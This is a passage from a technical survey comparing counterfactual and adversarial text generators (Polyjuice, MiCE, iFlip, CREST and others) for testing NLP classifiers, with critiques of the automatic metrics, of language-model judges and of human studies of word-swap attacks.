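Polyjuice outputs a sentence and, at most, the name of a change, but not the correct label. Negating the running example could produce "I am not disappointed with the service", which reverses the complaint, but a topic classifier should give both sentences the same label. *AutoCAD* (2022) makes the same criticism, noting that the generator doesn't target a particular label, so human annotators still have to label its output.

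Crowdworkers judged that between 40% and 63% of the generated sentences kept the seed's label, depending on the task. If a tester had run all of them as invariance tests, the expected label would have been wrong for between 37% and 60%. Assuming that every label had changed would have been wrong about as often.

Wu and colleagues therefore had people label the sentences. A worker saw the seed, its label and three new sentences, and could reject any that weren't fluent. The researchers kept a sentence only if two workers agreed on its label and at least one of them accepted it as fluent. One of the researchers also labelled 100 of the sentiment sentences and matched the workers on 88%. After all the quality checks, labelling took about 36 seconds per inference sentence, whereas people in earlier work took about two minutes to write one from scratch.

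Once labelled, the sentences can be used as directional tests. The researchers kept those whose label had changed and tested other people's published classifiers on them. The best sentiment classifier was right on 93.8% of the seeds and 84.9% of the changed sentences. For inference, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 72.3%.

A second criticism, made in *TIGTEC* (2023), is that Polyjuice can't be applied generally because paired examples don't exist for every classification task. This is only partly right, because Wu and colleagues trained Polyjuice without pairs from the inference and duplicate-question datasets that later supplied their seeds, and it still produced usable sentences for both. But it seems to lack a way to pick out the changes that matter. In a pilot on those two tasks, adding random Polyjuice sentences to a classifier's training data may have helped no more than adding the same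 number of ordinary examples. The researchers themselves then chose the places to edit. For example, they replaced the preposition in "His surfboard is beneath him" with a blank, and Polyjuice filled it with "next to".

### MiCE: edits aimed at one classifier

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, built a rewriter for a different purpose, to explain why a classifier gave one label and not another. MiCE does this by finding a small edit that makes the classifier give the other label, so every edit is made for a specific classifier and target label.

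It doesn't need sentence pairs. In the first stage, MiCE takes ordinary texts, hides the words that matter most to the classifier, puts the label in front of each text and trains a T5 model, called the editor, to restore the hidden words. The importance of word i is

importance(i) = Σ_k |∂s / ∂e_ik|

where s is the classifier's raw score for the label and e_ik is the k-th number in the word's embedding. The editor learns from this which words go with which label. If nobody has labelled the texts, the classifier's own predictions will do, and they worked about as well as human labels.

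In the second stage, the program puts the opposite label in front of the seed, hides the most important words and has the editor fill the gaps. With "positive" in front of "I am ___ with the service", the editor might write "really happy". The program uses binary search to choose what percentage of the words to hide, from 0% to 55%, starting at 27.5%, and generates 15 versions at each setting. If the classifier gives any of them the target label, the program hides fewer words next; otherwise it hides more. If no version gets the target label at any setting, the program keeps the three most promising versions and edits those again, for up to three rounds.

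On 5,000 film reviews, MiCE always found an edit that changed the classifier's answer, changing 17.3% of the words on average. An editor without the first stage succeeded 99.5% of the time but changed 36.0% of the words. A search with this many attempts will nearly always find some edit that works, and the training mainly makes the edit smaller. The search is slow, at about 15 seconds per review. Each round after the first requires 180 generated texts and 180 runs of the classifier.

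### Why such edits explain better than they test

One review in Ross, Marasović and Peters' results praises a film's acting, characters and story and ends with "7/10". MiCE changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the classifier switched from positive to negative. This edit works very well as an explanation because it shows that the classifier may rely on the score and ignore the rest of the review. Among the 902 reviews where editing 5% of the words or less was enough to change the classifier's answer, the researchers found that MiCE had removed and inserted ratings far more often than expected from their ordinary frequency.

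The same sentence makes a poor directional test with "negative" as the expected label, because the text is still overwhelmingly favourable and "positive" would be a defensible answer. MiCE does not check how a reader would label the edited text. According to the MiCE paper, the edits explain the classifier and need not resemble human edits, which aim to change the true label. In a comparison on 76 reviews, MiCE edited only 29.8% of the words that people changed.

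MiCE stops searching once the classifier gives the target label, which also determines the result of any test made from its output. The classifier passes every test that expects the target label and fails every test that expects the seed's label. These failure rates of 0% and 100% do not measure the classifier's error rate, and the same problem arises when a steering classifier is also the model under test.

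Polyjuice can be used to explain a classifier without this problem, because users choose the sentences after generating them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) questions whether the result really explains the classifier, since the classifier only filters the sentences, but the filtering was informative in a study by Wu and colleagues. They picked Polyjuice sentences on which a classifier's behaviour contradicted standard scores of how much each word matters. Thirteen graduate students, who had seen those scores and tried out sentences of their own, then predicted the classifier's answers and were wrong 45% of the time, little better than guessing. A tester can instead take sentences from the same pool without looking at the classifier's answers, so that the selection doesn't bias the failure rate.

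### Prompting a large language model

Large language models can rewrite sentences without task-specific fine-tuning. A typical prompt includes the text, its current label and an instruction to change the text as little as possible so that a different label applies. This approach needs no sentence pairs and, unlike Polyjuice, lets the user specify a target label. However, the rewritten sentence may not fit that label.

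Prompts often break the job into steps. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave the model one worked example and had it find the words that matter most for the label, think of replacements that suit the new label, and put them in. In the running example, it would presumably replace "disappointed" with "delighted". This is still word substitution, but with a better source of words. A model that could write "The service let me down" will seldom do so when the prompt asks for minimal changes, so much of the variety in a rewriter's output depends on the instruction.

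*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of prompting on film reviews and inference. Ten open models, with about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, labelled a text, tried to change their own label by editing the text, and then labelled the result. Asking a model to name its reasons before editing gave smaller edits that more closely matched the words people had marked as evidence, but fewer edits changed the label. Keeping the first answer and the editing request in one conversation worked best in 12 of 20 settings.

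Each doubling in model size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of successful edits. It is hard to say how much of this is better writing, because the same model also judged the result, and a larger model is probably better at recognising a good edit too. When Wang, Nguyen and colleagues used a separate BERT classifier as the judge, size made less difference. On English topic classification, a model with 7 billion parameters changed the classifier's answer for 92.16% of texts and one with 70 billion for 87.25%. (The two come from different families, so this comparison is rough.)

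### iFlip: try, check and try again

A single prompt often fails to change the classifier's answer. iFlip, from Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, adds a loop:

1. The rewriting model gets the text, its current label and a target label, and writes a first version.
2. The classifier labels this version. If it gives the target label, iFlip stops.
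3. Otherwise the rewriting model gets its failed attempt back with feedback and tries again, up to five times.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its answer, a list of the words that most influenced that answer, a critique that the rewriting model writes, or all three. Writing the critique takes an extra run of the rewriting model for every attempt.

The researchers compared iFlip with three other prompting methods. FIZLE prompts the model once, with no guidance. CGG also prompts it once but lists the most important quarter of the words. Causal What-Ifs lets the model reflect on its attempts and revise them, without feedback from the classifier. The table shows the percentage of labels flipped for a BERT classifier, with LLaMA 3.3 (70 billion parameters) as the rewriter. In the inference task, the rewriter changed either the premise (the first sentence) or the hypothesis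 (the second).

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Inference, premise | Inference, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 92.4 | 41.6 | 40.2 | 53.4 |
| CGG | 88.7 | 52.6 | 30.7 | 27.1 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2 | 63.6 | 37.2 | 42.0 |
| iFlip, written critique | 99.6 | 90.0 | 56.6 | 68.0 |
| iFlip, combined | 100.0 | 97.5 | 59.2 | 60.2 |

Film reviews are easy, and iFlip hardly ever needed a second attempt on them. The gains on news are large, but the texts were also less similar to their seeds. Similarity, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.707 for FIZLE, 0.527 for iFlip with a written critique and 0.460 for the combined version.

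Most of the method's improvement over FIZLE appears to come from checking each attempt and stopping at the first success, rather than from the feedback itself. With a smaller rewriter, OLMo2-7B, FIZLE changed the classifier's answer for 30.8% of news texts. Repeated attempts reached 74.2% without any feedback and 73.5% with a written critique. Feedback naming the most important words, by one standard measure, reached 80.2%, while feedback naming random words reached 79.4%. When the loop continued after a success, the rate with a written critique fell to 54.8%, because later revisions undid edits that had already worked.

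Like MiCE, iFlip searches against the model under test, so it can reject a valid test because the model fails it. In one of Wang, Wang and Feldhus' examples, the premise described a girl pushing a scooter over grass, the hypothesis was "The girl is outside", and the target label was "contradiction". The first rewrite put the girl "inside playing with a pink scooter". This contradicts the hypothesis, so it was a valid directional test, and BERT failed it by answering "neutral". iFlip treated the result as a failure of the rewriter and kept rewriting. By the fourth attempt the girl was "indoors riding a pink scooter", and BERT wrongly answered that the hypothesis followed. The flip rate counts this as a success because the answer had changed.

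Some of iFlip's advantage also disappears when edits that LLaMA made for BERT are tested on RoBERTa. On news, iFlip with a written critique still had a flip rate of 78.2%, against 34.5% for FIZLE. On film reviews the two were almost level. On inference FIZLE did better, at 75.9% against 62.4% for premises and 82.1% against 72.6% for hypotheses. A plain request for a contradiction may produce a sentence that most classifiers label correctly, whereas an edit that stops once BERT's label changes may depend on BERT's mistakes.

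Three people also rated ten news examples from each of three methods. They gave iFlip an average of 5.13 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, compared with 2.93 for FIZLE and 2.67 for CGG. They judged the edits as explanations, so their scores don't measure whether the new labels were right.

### Errors in six languages

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues prompted three models, always in English, to rewrite texts in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. The classifier was a multilingual BERT. The flip rate was between 73% and 92% for topic classification and between 34% and 51% for inference, and results were usually better in English than in the other languages.

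They also tried rewriting the English text and translating the result. In most cases, this changed the classifier's answer more often than rewriting in the target language, but the sentences were less similar to their seeds. In Swahili inference with LLaMA, similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.34. A translation can differ from the seed in many places unrelated to the intended change, which makes a failure harder to interpret.

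The researchers describe four kinds of error:

- **Copying.** The model returns the seed unchanged. This happened for 6.7% of the topic texts and 2.1% of the inference texts.
- **Negation.** The model adds a "not" and leaves the rest alone, which often doesn't produce the target label. A sentence about an election is still about politics when somebody negates it.
- **Inconsistency.** The model adds a statement that fits the new label but contradicts what it has kept, for instance that an event took place and that it was forbidden.
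- **Language confusion.** The model answers in the wrong language, usually English. Arabic and Swahili suffered most.

A program can catch the first and last of these by comparing texts and detecting the language. The other two are harder to catch because the sentence may be fluent and close to its seed. The classifier's answer isn't a reliable check either, because in topic classification many edits changed that answer without changing the text's true label.

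### What each design needs

| | Polyjuice | MiCE | Single prompt | iFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 186,451 for training | none | none | none |
| Texts from the task for training | none | yes, with human or predicted labels | none | none |
| Access to the model under test | none | gradients | none | answers, plus probabilities or word importance for some feedback |
| Expected label | from people or a separate classifier | the target, if a check confirms it | the target, if a check confirms it | the target, if a check confirms it |
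| Main computing cost | about 8 hours of training on two graphics cards | training an editor, then about 15 seconds per review | one run of a large model per text | up to six attempts per text, plus any feedback |

Later users can run the published Polyjuice model without training it, so labelling takes most of their time. At 36 seconds each, labelling a thousand inference sentences takes a person ten hours. MiCE would take a little over four hours of computing to edit a thousand film reviews, but each new classification task needs its own editor. iFlip's running time depends heavily on the type of feedback. Wang, Wang and Feldhus report that OLMo2-7B took 7.3 hours on the news texts with confidence scores and 17.9 hours with written critiques, and that the critiques gave a slightly lower flip rate in that setting.

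With a single prompt, the model under test does not help write or choose the sentences, which is an advantage for a behavioural test. The sentences may still not match the labels requested in the prompt, so a person or a separate classifier has to check them, as with Polyjuice's output.

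## Comparisons by automatic scores

Having people read thousands of generated sentences is expensive, so most comparisons use scores a program can calculate. These scores measure whether the label changed, how close the new sentence is to its seed, how fluent it is, and how much the outputs differ from one another. None of them measures label validity directly. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists "validity" among its criteria, but there it means that a classifier gives the rewritten text the desired label, even if a reader would disagree.

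### The formulas

The label-flip rate needs a classifier f to act as judge. For N seeds x_i and their changed versions x_i′, *iFlip* defines it as

flip rate = (1/N) Σ_i 1[f(x_i) ≠ f(x_i′)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Some papers replace f(x_i) with the seed's label in the dataset. Every seed that the judge misreads may then count as a flip, even if the generator returns it unchanged. Others count only outputs that receive the target label. With two labels this makes little difference, but with 14 labels an output can leave its old class and still miss the target.

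Content preservation is usually the cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings, where e(x) is the list of numbers that a pretrained encoder computes for x:

similarity = e(x) · e(x′) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x′)‖)

Fluency is usually perplexity under GPT-2. For a text of n tokens y₁ to y_n,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ_t log p(y_t | y₁ … y_{t−1}) )

If GPT-2 gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01, their product is 0.0001 and the perplexity is 10. The perplexity would be the same if each token had been one of ten equally likely options.

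BLEU comes from machine translation and measures how many short runs of tokens one text shares with another:

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the new text's single tokens that also occur in the reference text, p₂ is the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and so on up to runs of four. BP is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. Using the seed as the reference measures how much of the seed survives. Self-BLEU instead compares the K outputs made from one seed with each other:

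self-BLEU = (1/K) Σ_k BLEU-4(output k, the other K − 1 outputs)

A high self-BLEU means the sentences vary little. Self-BERTScore works the same way but matches tokens by their embeddings, so "happy" and "pleased" count as nearly the same.

Two other scores count edits. Token distance (also called Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, often divided by the length of the seed. Tree-edit distance counts the edits between the sentences' grammatical trees, which show how words combine into phrases.

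### A worked example

The table shows scores for four test sentences made from "I am very disappointed with the service." The scoring counts the full stop as a token and ignores capitalization.

| Test sentence | Label a reader would give | BLEU-4 against the seed | Token distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am very dissatisfied with the service. | negative | 0.50 | 1 |
| I am very pleased with the service. | positive | 0.50 | 1 |
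| I am very witty with the service. | unclear | 0.50 | 1 |
| The service let me down. | negative | 0.00 | 7 |

In each of the first three sentences, 7 of 8 tokens match the seed, as do 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 1 of 5 runs of four. The product of these shares is 0.0625, and its fourth root, the BLEU score, is 0.50. A sound invariance test, a reversed complaint and nonsense therefore get the same score. Their tree-edit distances are also the same if the parser treats all three new words as adjectives.

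The last sentence is also a valid invariance test, but it scores worst on both measures of closeness. Its BLEU is zero because it shares no run of three tokens with the seed. Distance from the seed doesn't show how varied the outputs are, since a generator that returned this sentence five times would get the lowest possible BLEU against the seed and the highest possible self-BLEU.

A judge that reads like a person would report one flip among the four sentences, or two if it takes "witty" as praise.

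### GYC against three baselines

Madaan and colleagues compared GYC with three other generators on DBpedia (encyclopedia entries in 14 classes), AG News (news stories in four topics) and Yelp (reviews of at most 15 words, positive or negative). Masked-LM and CheckList each replace one random word with a masked language model's prediction, and PPLM continues the seed's first two words. The researchers fine-tuned XLNet, a pretrained language model, on each dataset and used it as the judge. Each table cell gives the results for DBpedia / AG News / Yelp.

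| Method | Label flips, % | Content preservation | Self-BERTScore | Tree-edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList baseline | 24.03 / 27.27 / 4.00 | 0.90 / 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.38 / 0.97 / 0.72 |
| Masked-LM | 30.00 / 37.80 / 10.87 | 0.89 / 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 1.67 / 1.40 |
| PPLM | 75.29 / 42.19 / 35.55 | 0.18 / 0.20 / 0.31 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.87 | 3.76 / 3.35 / 4.00 |
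| GYC | 72.09 / 42.76 / 70.29 | 0.56 / 0.77 / 0.61 | 0.87 / 0.90 / 0.88 | 2.87 / 1.79 / 2.69 |

Madaan and colleagues treat a high flip score as good, and GYC has by far the highest on Yelp. But GYC was the only one of the four methods meant to change the label. The methods suit different tests, and for invariance tests, which require the label to stay the same, a low score is better. By that standard, CheckList's 4.00% is the best result on Yelp, since the judge still gave 96% of its sentences the old label, and GYC's 70.29% is very poor.

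A generator can also flip labels by writing text unrelated to its seed. If the judge spreads its answers to such text evenly over k classes, the label changes with probability 1 − 1/k, which is 50% on Yelp, 75% on AG News and 93% on DBpedia. PPLM's flip rate of 75.29% on DBpedia, with a content preservation of 0.18, is therefore not evidence of skill. Madaan and colleagues attribute it to the number of classes and to how close some of them are, such as "Natural Place" and "Village".

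The AG News results are the hardest to interpret. GYC leads Masked-LM by only five percentage points, and Masked-LM's replacement of one random word probably doesn't change the topic of 37.80% of news stories. Some of these flips are probably the judge's mistakes. Madaan and colleagues compare the judge's answer with the seed's label, but they don't report the judge's accuracy or its score on unchanged seeds. The score on unchanged seeds would show how much to subtract for the judge's mistakes.

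GYC produces more flips than the single-word methods but preserves less content and structure. On Yelp its content preservation is 0.61, against 0.85 for CheckList, and its tree-edit distance is nearly four times CheckList's. Madaan and colleagues say that the relevant comparison on these two scores is with PPLM, which also writes freely. That is reasonable, but they count GYC's lead over the single-word methods on flips as a success, so their main comparison changes with the score. They also average all four scores into one, on which GYC comes first. A tester who wants invariance tests would have to reverse the flip score, and another method could then come first.

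Thirty people also rated 600 sentences from 1 to 5 for grammar, plausibility, fluency, change of sentiment and preservation of content, without knowing which method had produced them. GYC scored better on all five than the only other method in the study, the gradient attack that produced "I am very witty with the service". That attack is weak and does not appear in the automatic comparison, so the ratings don't show whether people would also prefer GYC to the single-word replacements, or whether the automatic scores agree with human judgement.

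### CASPer's table and its puzzles

For CASPer, Madaan and colleagues ran a comparison that also included HotFlip and Polyjuice. The task was to turn negative reviews positive. Each cell gives the results for Yelp / IMDB (film reviews).

| Method | Content preservation | Perplexity as printed | BLEU-4 against the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-LM | 0.30 / 0.29 | 3.82 / 3.05 | 0.903 / 0.903 |
| CheckList baseline | 0.321 / 0.30 | 3.79 / 3.12 | 0.530 / 0.909 |
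| PPLM | 0.064 / 0.048 | 3.544 / 3.35 | 0.064 / 0.042 |
| HotFlip | 0.365 / 0.291 | 3.95 / 3.69 | not given |
| Polyjuice | 0.212 / 0.317 | 3.64 / 3.331 | 0.521 / 0.861 |
| CASPer | 0.202 / 0.231 | 3.44 / 2.80 | 0.309 / 0.231 |

The purpose was to change the sentiment, but the table has no column for label flips, so it doesn't show how often any method succeeded. CASPer has the best perplexity on both datasets and the second-lowest BLEU, after PPLM. It is second from bottom on content preservation, so the claim that it competes with CheckList on this score is generous.

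Madaan and colleagues present BLEU against the seed as a measure of diversity, with lower scores meaning more diverse outputs. As the worked example shows, it only measures how far the outputs are from the seed. A proper test of diversity would compare the outputs with each other, as Madaan and colleagues did in their earlier paper.

For unknown reasons, the content scores are on a different scale from those in the GYC comparison, so CASPer's 0.202 can't be compared with GYC's 0.61. The CheckList baseline scored 0.85 on Yelp there and 0.321 here, although both papers cite the same sentence-embedding method and the baseline still fills one gap with RoBERTa. Longer reviews wouldn't explain the drop, because one changed word matters less in a long text. On IMDB, Masked-LM's content score is only 0.29, even though its BLEU of 0.903 means that nearly all of the review was unchanged. A plain cosine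 similarity between two such similar texts should be close to 1.

The perplexities in CASPer's table are also implausible as printed. A value of 3 would mean that GPT-2 could narrow down each next token of a film review to about three equally likely options. *FitCF* reports much higher GPT-2 perplexities for untouched texts, with 95.72 for AG News and 309.53 for short film-review sentences. CASPer's numbers are most likely natural logarithms, though the paper describes them simply as perplexity.

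If the perplexity scores are natural logarithms, the differences are larger than they look. On Yelp, CASPer's 3.44 and HotFlip's 3.95 become 31 and 52. Even then, Masked-LM's almost unchanged IMDB reviews would have a perplexity of about 21, well below the 66.51 that other researchers report for original IMDB reviews.

A good average also hides some very poor sentences. One of CASPer's supposedly positive film reviews ends "It's a wonderful salute wives lenders acknowledge".

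Neither comparison had a person filter the baselines' output, and neither tested CheckList's templates.

### CREST and MiCE at the same distance

A comparison of two generators is fairer when both change about the same amount of text. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) reports figures for such a comparison with MiCE. CREST works much like MiCE, but a separately trained model chooses which words to hide, up to a fixed share of the text. For the comparison, the researchers gave MiCE a T5-based classifier and turned off its validity filter.

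"Validity" in the table is the share of outputs to which an independent RoBERTa classifier gives the target label. For Polyjuice, which has no target label, it can only show how often the label changed. Each cell gives the result for IMDB, then for SNLI, a dataset for the inference task. Edit distance is relative to the length of the text.

| Source of the texts | Validity, % | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Edit distance |
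|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 97.95 / 96.75 | 66.51 / 63.52 | – | – |
| Human edits | 93.44 / 93.88 | 72.89 / 65.25 | 81.67 / 35.82 | 0.14 / 0.42 |
| Polyjuice | 36.69 / 41.80 | 68.59 / 62.62 | 56.41 / 39.01 | 0.45 / 0.40 |
| MiCE, binary search | 72.13 / 76.17 | 76.72 / 63.94 | 73.76 / 42.18 | 0.20 / 0.35 |
| MiCE, 30% hidden | 76.80 / 77.26 | 79.35 / 59.71 | 49.64 / 34.08 | 0.39 / 0.40 |
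| MiCE, 50% hidden | 83.20 / 84.48 | 89.92 / 68.32 | 20.71 / 24.27 | 0.65 / 0.52 |
| CREST, 30% hidden | 75.82 / 75.45 | 67.29 / 62.00 | 57.58 / 41.36 | 0.33 / 0.29 |
| CREST, 50% hidden | 93.24 / 81.23 | 50.69 / 62.60 | 23.08 / 30.53 | 0.66 / 0.41 |

On film reviews with half the text hidden, CREST is clearly better than MiCE on validity and perplexity at almost the same edit distance. MiCE's texts also shrank from about 184 tokens to 116, while CREST's grew slightly to 194. With 30% hidden, the two methods have about the same validity, but CREST's perplexity is lower. The inference results are closer. In Treviso and colleagues' own figures, MiCE has the better perplexity at a distance of about 0.40 (59.71 against 62.60), although they write that CREST surpasses MiCE "across the board" at that distance.

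Human edits of film reviews reached a validity of 93.44% with an edit distance of 0.14. CREST matched that validity only at a distance of 0.66, which amounts to rewriting most of the review. This is a serious drawback for a directional test, which should isolate one cause of failure, but it would matter less to a tester who only wants a correctly labelled positive review.

MiCE's success rate also depends heavily on the judge. In its own paper, MiCE changed the classifier's answer on every film review because it kept searching until the answer changed. With the filter off and an independent judge, MiCE with binary search changed the answer 72.13% of the time.

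The self-BLEU column should be read with caution. The crowdworkers wrote only one version of each film review, so their score of 81.67 can't measure variety among versions of the same seed. On IMDB, self-BLEU also falls almost steadily as edit distance rises, which suggests that it adds little information beyond edit distance.

In a human study, two people rated 50 film reviews and two others rated 50 inference examples for validity and naturalness. They rated CREST above MiCE, which agrees with the automatic scores. They rated the human edits above both, although perplexity indicates that CREST's film reviews are more fluent than the human edits and even the originals.

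### CEval's human yardstick

The papers so far used different judges, datasets and scales. *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) is a benchmark that scores every method the same way. It includes MiCE, CREST, a gradient attack called GBDA, and Llama 2, an open language model given a plain prompt with one worked example, as well as edits by experts and crowdworkers. The judge for film reviews was a BERT classifier with 89% accuracy.

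The table gives the results on 488 film reviews. Diversity is the token distance between two versions of the same review. Text quality is ChatGPT's average rating, from 1 to 5, for grammar, cohesion and fluency.

| Editor | Flip rate | Perplexity | Token distance | Diversity | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 1.00 | 62.1 | 38.5 | 48.4 | 2.77 |
| GBDA | 0.97 | 84.1 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 2.30 |
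| CREST | 0.71 | 44.7 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 2.27 |
| Llama 2 | 0.70 | 41.3 | 73.9 | 61.6 | 3.14 |
| Experts | 0.81 | 56.2 | 29.3 | 38.7 | 2.96 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.85 | 52.4 | 25.0 | 38.7 | 2.93 |

Between 15% and 19% of the human edits did not flip the prediction, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to errors by the classifier. If they are right, most of these edits are valid directional tests that BERT failed, which is what a tester hopes to find. MiCE and GBDA, the two methods with higher flip rates than the human editors, both had access to the classifier that judged the flips, so a flip rate above the human one is a warning sign.

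A second score, the average change in the probability of the target label, shows how these flips come about:

ΔP = (1/N) Σ_i [ p(target | x_i′) − p(target | x_i) ]

MiCE flips more labels than GBDA but has a smaller ΔP (0.91 vs. 0.96). Many of its edits barely cross the classifier's boundary, which is expected because MiCE searches for the smallest edit that flips the label.

On inference, the flip rate fell to 0.39 for both Llama 2 and CREST, compared with 0.75 for crowdworkers. The CREST paper reported a validity of 75% to 81% on the same dataset, about twice as high, but it used a different judge and left out neutral examples.

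The two fluency measures rank the methods differently. CREST has the second-best perplexity but the lowest quality rating. Both measures rank Llama 2 above the human editors, so language models may be biased towards text written by language models. Rating the texts with another model, Mistral-7B, gave nearly the same ranking, but the two raters are similar and may share a bias.

Diversity adds little information beyond distance from the seed. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the two, probably because small edits leave little room for variation. Diversity also depends on temperature, a setting unrelated to the method that controls how random a model's word choices are. Raising Llama 2's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased its diversity from 28.3 to 61.6, while text quality hardly changed.

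### Language models as writers and judges

Later comparisons include stronger language models and often use them as judges too. *FitCF* tested Polyjuice, BAE and prompted models on news topics and short film-review sentences. Polyjuice flipped 18.6% of the news labels and BAE 19.5%. FIZLE, a prompting method, flipped 93.5% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. *FitCF*'s own method, which adds automatically generated examples to the prompt, flipped 94.0% to 96.0% with the same model.

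Part of the gap comes from the methods' different aims. BAE is designed to keep the meaning and Polyjuice has no target label, while the prompts tell the model to flip the label. BAE also changed far less of the text, with a relative edit distance of 0.12 on news compared with 0.61 for FIZLE.

The prompted models also judged whether their own outputs changed the label. With Qwen2.5, a family of open models, FIZLE's flip rate on news was 49.0% for the 32-billion-parameter version and only 21.5% for the 72-billion one. *FitCF* suggests that the largest model understands the context better and is less likely to judge that a label has changed. If so, the small Llama's 93.5% is partly due to its lenient judging.

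Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, checked such judges against people. Five language models rewrote texts from three datasets with two prompting methods. Ninety native English speakers labelled 45 rewrites for each combination, and the researchers compared the resulting flip rates with those from several judge models. (The researchers write that they subtracted the readers' flip rates from the judges', but that would make some of the judges' rates negative and others higher than 100%. The printed differences only make sense the other way round.)

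The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 rewrote film-review sentences with FIZLE, and people found that 42.2% of the rewrites had changed the label. When the model evaluated its own rewrites, the figure was about 85.6%. With 45 texts, sampling error is about 14 percentage points either way, far less than the gap between the two figures.

On film reviews, every judge counted more flips than the readers in nine of the ten combinations. On inference, the judges counted fewer, with figures from about 38% to 86%, while the readers counted 100% every time. A fixed correction wouldn't work because the errors run in both directions. Even the best judges in *Truth or Twist?* differed from the readers by 22.78 percentage points on average. The readers' 100% is also somewhat doubtful, because their agreement with one another was only moderate (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and Nguyen,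 Youssef and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* that language models have more trouble flipping labels on inference than on sentiment.

The most reliable judges came from a different model family from the model that wrote the sentences and had not been trained on the dataset being tested. Classifiers trained on that dataset were the most accurate on ordinary examples, but their labels were often among those that agreed least with the human readers' labels. Wang and colleagues suspect that this training biases them. The XLNet judge in GYC's comparison, the RoBERTa judge in CREST's and the BERT judge in CEval were all trained this way, which is a reason to distrust small differences in those tables.

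Changing the judge does not remove every bias. Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues gave language models texts with wrong labels and found that the models strongly tended to agree with whatever label they were given, though GPT-4 did so less. A tester who uses a language model to check expected labels should therefore have it label the text without including the expected label in the prompt. Despite these problems, the flip rate is still the main score in Wang and colleagues' 2026 study of six languages.

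## What human readers say about generated tests

Even good automatic judges can differ from human readers by more than 20 percentage points, so showing the sentences to people gives better evidence of label validity. Most studies that do this examine adversarial attacks, and their readers saw only sentences that had changed a classifier's answer.

### A survey of nine word-swapping attacks

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 adults. They ran nine attacks from the TextAttack library, at default settings, against sentiment classifiers for long film reviews, short film-review sentences and Yelp reviews. The attacks changed a classifier's answer on 25,283 texts. The survey used about 3,000 of these, none longer than 50 words, with as even a mix of small and large changes as the available texts allowed.

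Each participant first read five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in mixed order. They labelled each one positive or negative, rated how clear it was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts and tried to find the changed words, knowing how many there were. Finally, they compared those texts with their originals.

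Readers gave the expected label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. The second figure matters because it shows that readers disagree with the dataset about one original in nine. The attacks are therefore not to blame for all of the 28.14% of altered texts that got the other label. If readers misread altered texts as often as originals, and q is the share of altered texts whose sentiment really reversed, then

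share with expected label = (1 − q) × 0.8878 + q × 0.1122

which gives q = 22% overall. The table applies the same formula to each attack. Clarity and preservation of meaning are average ratings from 1 to 4.

| Attack | Source of new words | Expected label, % | Estimated reversals, % | Suspected of alteration, % | Clarity | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | counter-fitted embeddings | 87.5 | 2 | 59.1 | 2.70 | 2.58 |
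| Kuleshov | counter-fitted embeddings | 86.8 | 3 | 63.9 | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | counter-fitted embeddings | 85.9 | 4 | 61.5 | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| FGA | counter-fitted embeddings | 84.2 | 6 | 46.5 | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8 | 18 | 65.5 | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | masked language model | 71.1 | 23 | 63.9 | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PSO | HowNet | 63.5 | 33 | 68.5 | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BAE | masked language model | 55.4 | 43 | 50.6 | 2.64 | 1.70 |
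| CLARE | masked language model | 55.4 | 43 | 55.9 | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| Original texts | – | 88.8 | – | 21.4 | 3.44 | – |

The estimates are rough. Participants had to choose positive or negative, so a text with no clear sentiment would split them about evenly, and about half of its ratings would count as reversals. Most attacks received around 200 ratings, which gives a sampling error of five to seven points either way, and FGA and IGA received about half as many. Still, the 30-point gap between TextFooler and the two lowest attacks is far too large to be due to chance.

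### Why the source of the words matters

The four attacks that use counter-fitted embeddings rank first, and readers labelled their texts about as accurately as the originals. FGA and IGA use genetic algorithms, while TextFooler and Kuleshov search greedily, but all four draw on a list of candidates from which counter-fitting has removed most antonyms. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, often for the wrong sense of a word. PSO uses HowNet, a database that breaks words down into small units of meaning, and words that share these units need not be synonyms.

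CLARE uses a masked language model, and such models readily supply words of the opposite sentiment. Of the nine methods, CLARE produced the second clearest texts, but they tied with BAE's for the worst at keeping the original meaning. PWWS's texts were the least clear, but readers gave them the expected label in three cases out of four. A tester who checks generated sentences only for odd wording would therefore reject many of PWWS's valid tests and accept many of CLARE's invalid ones.

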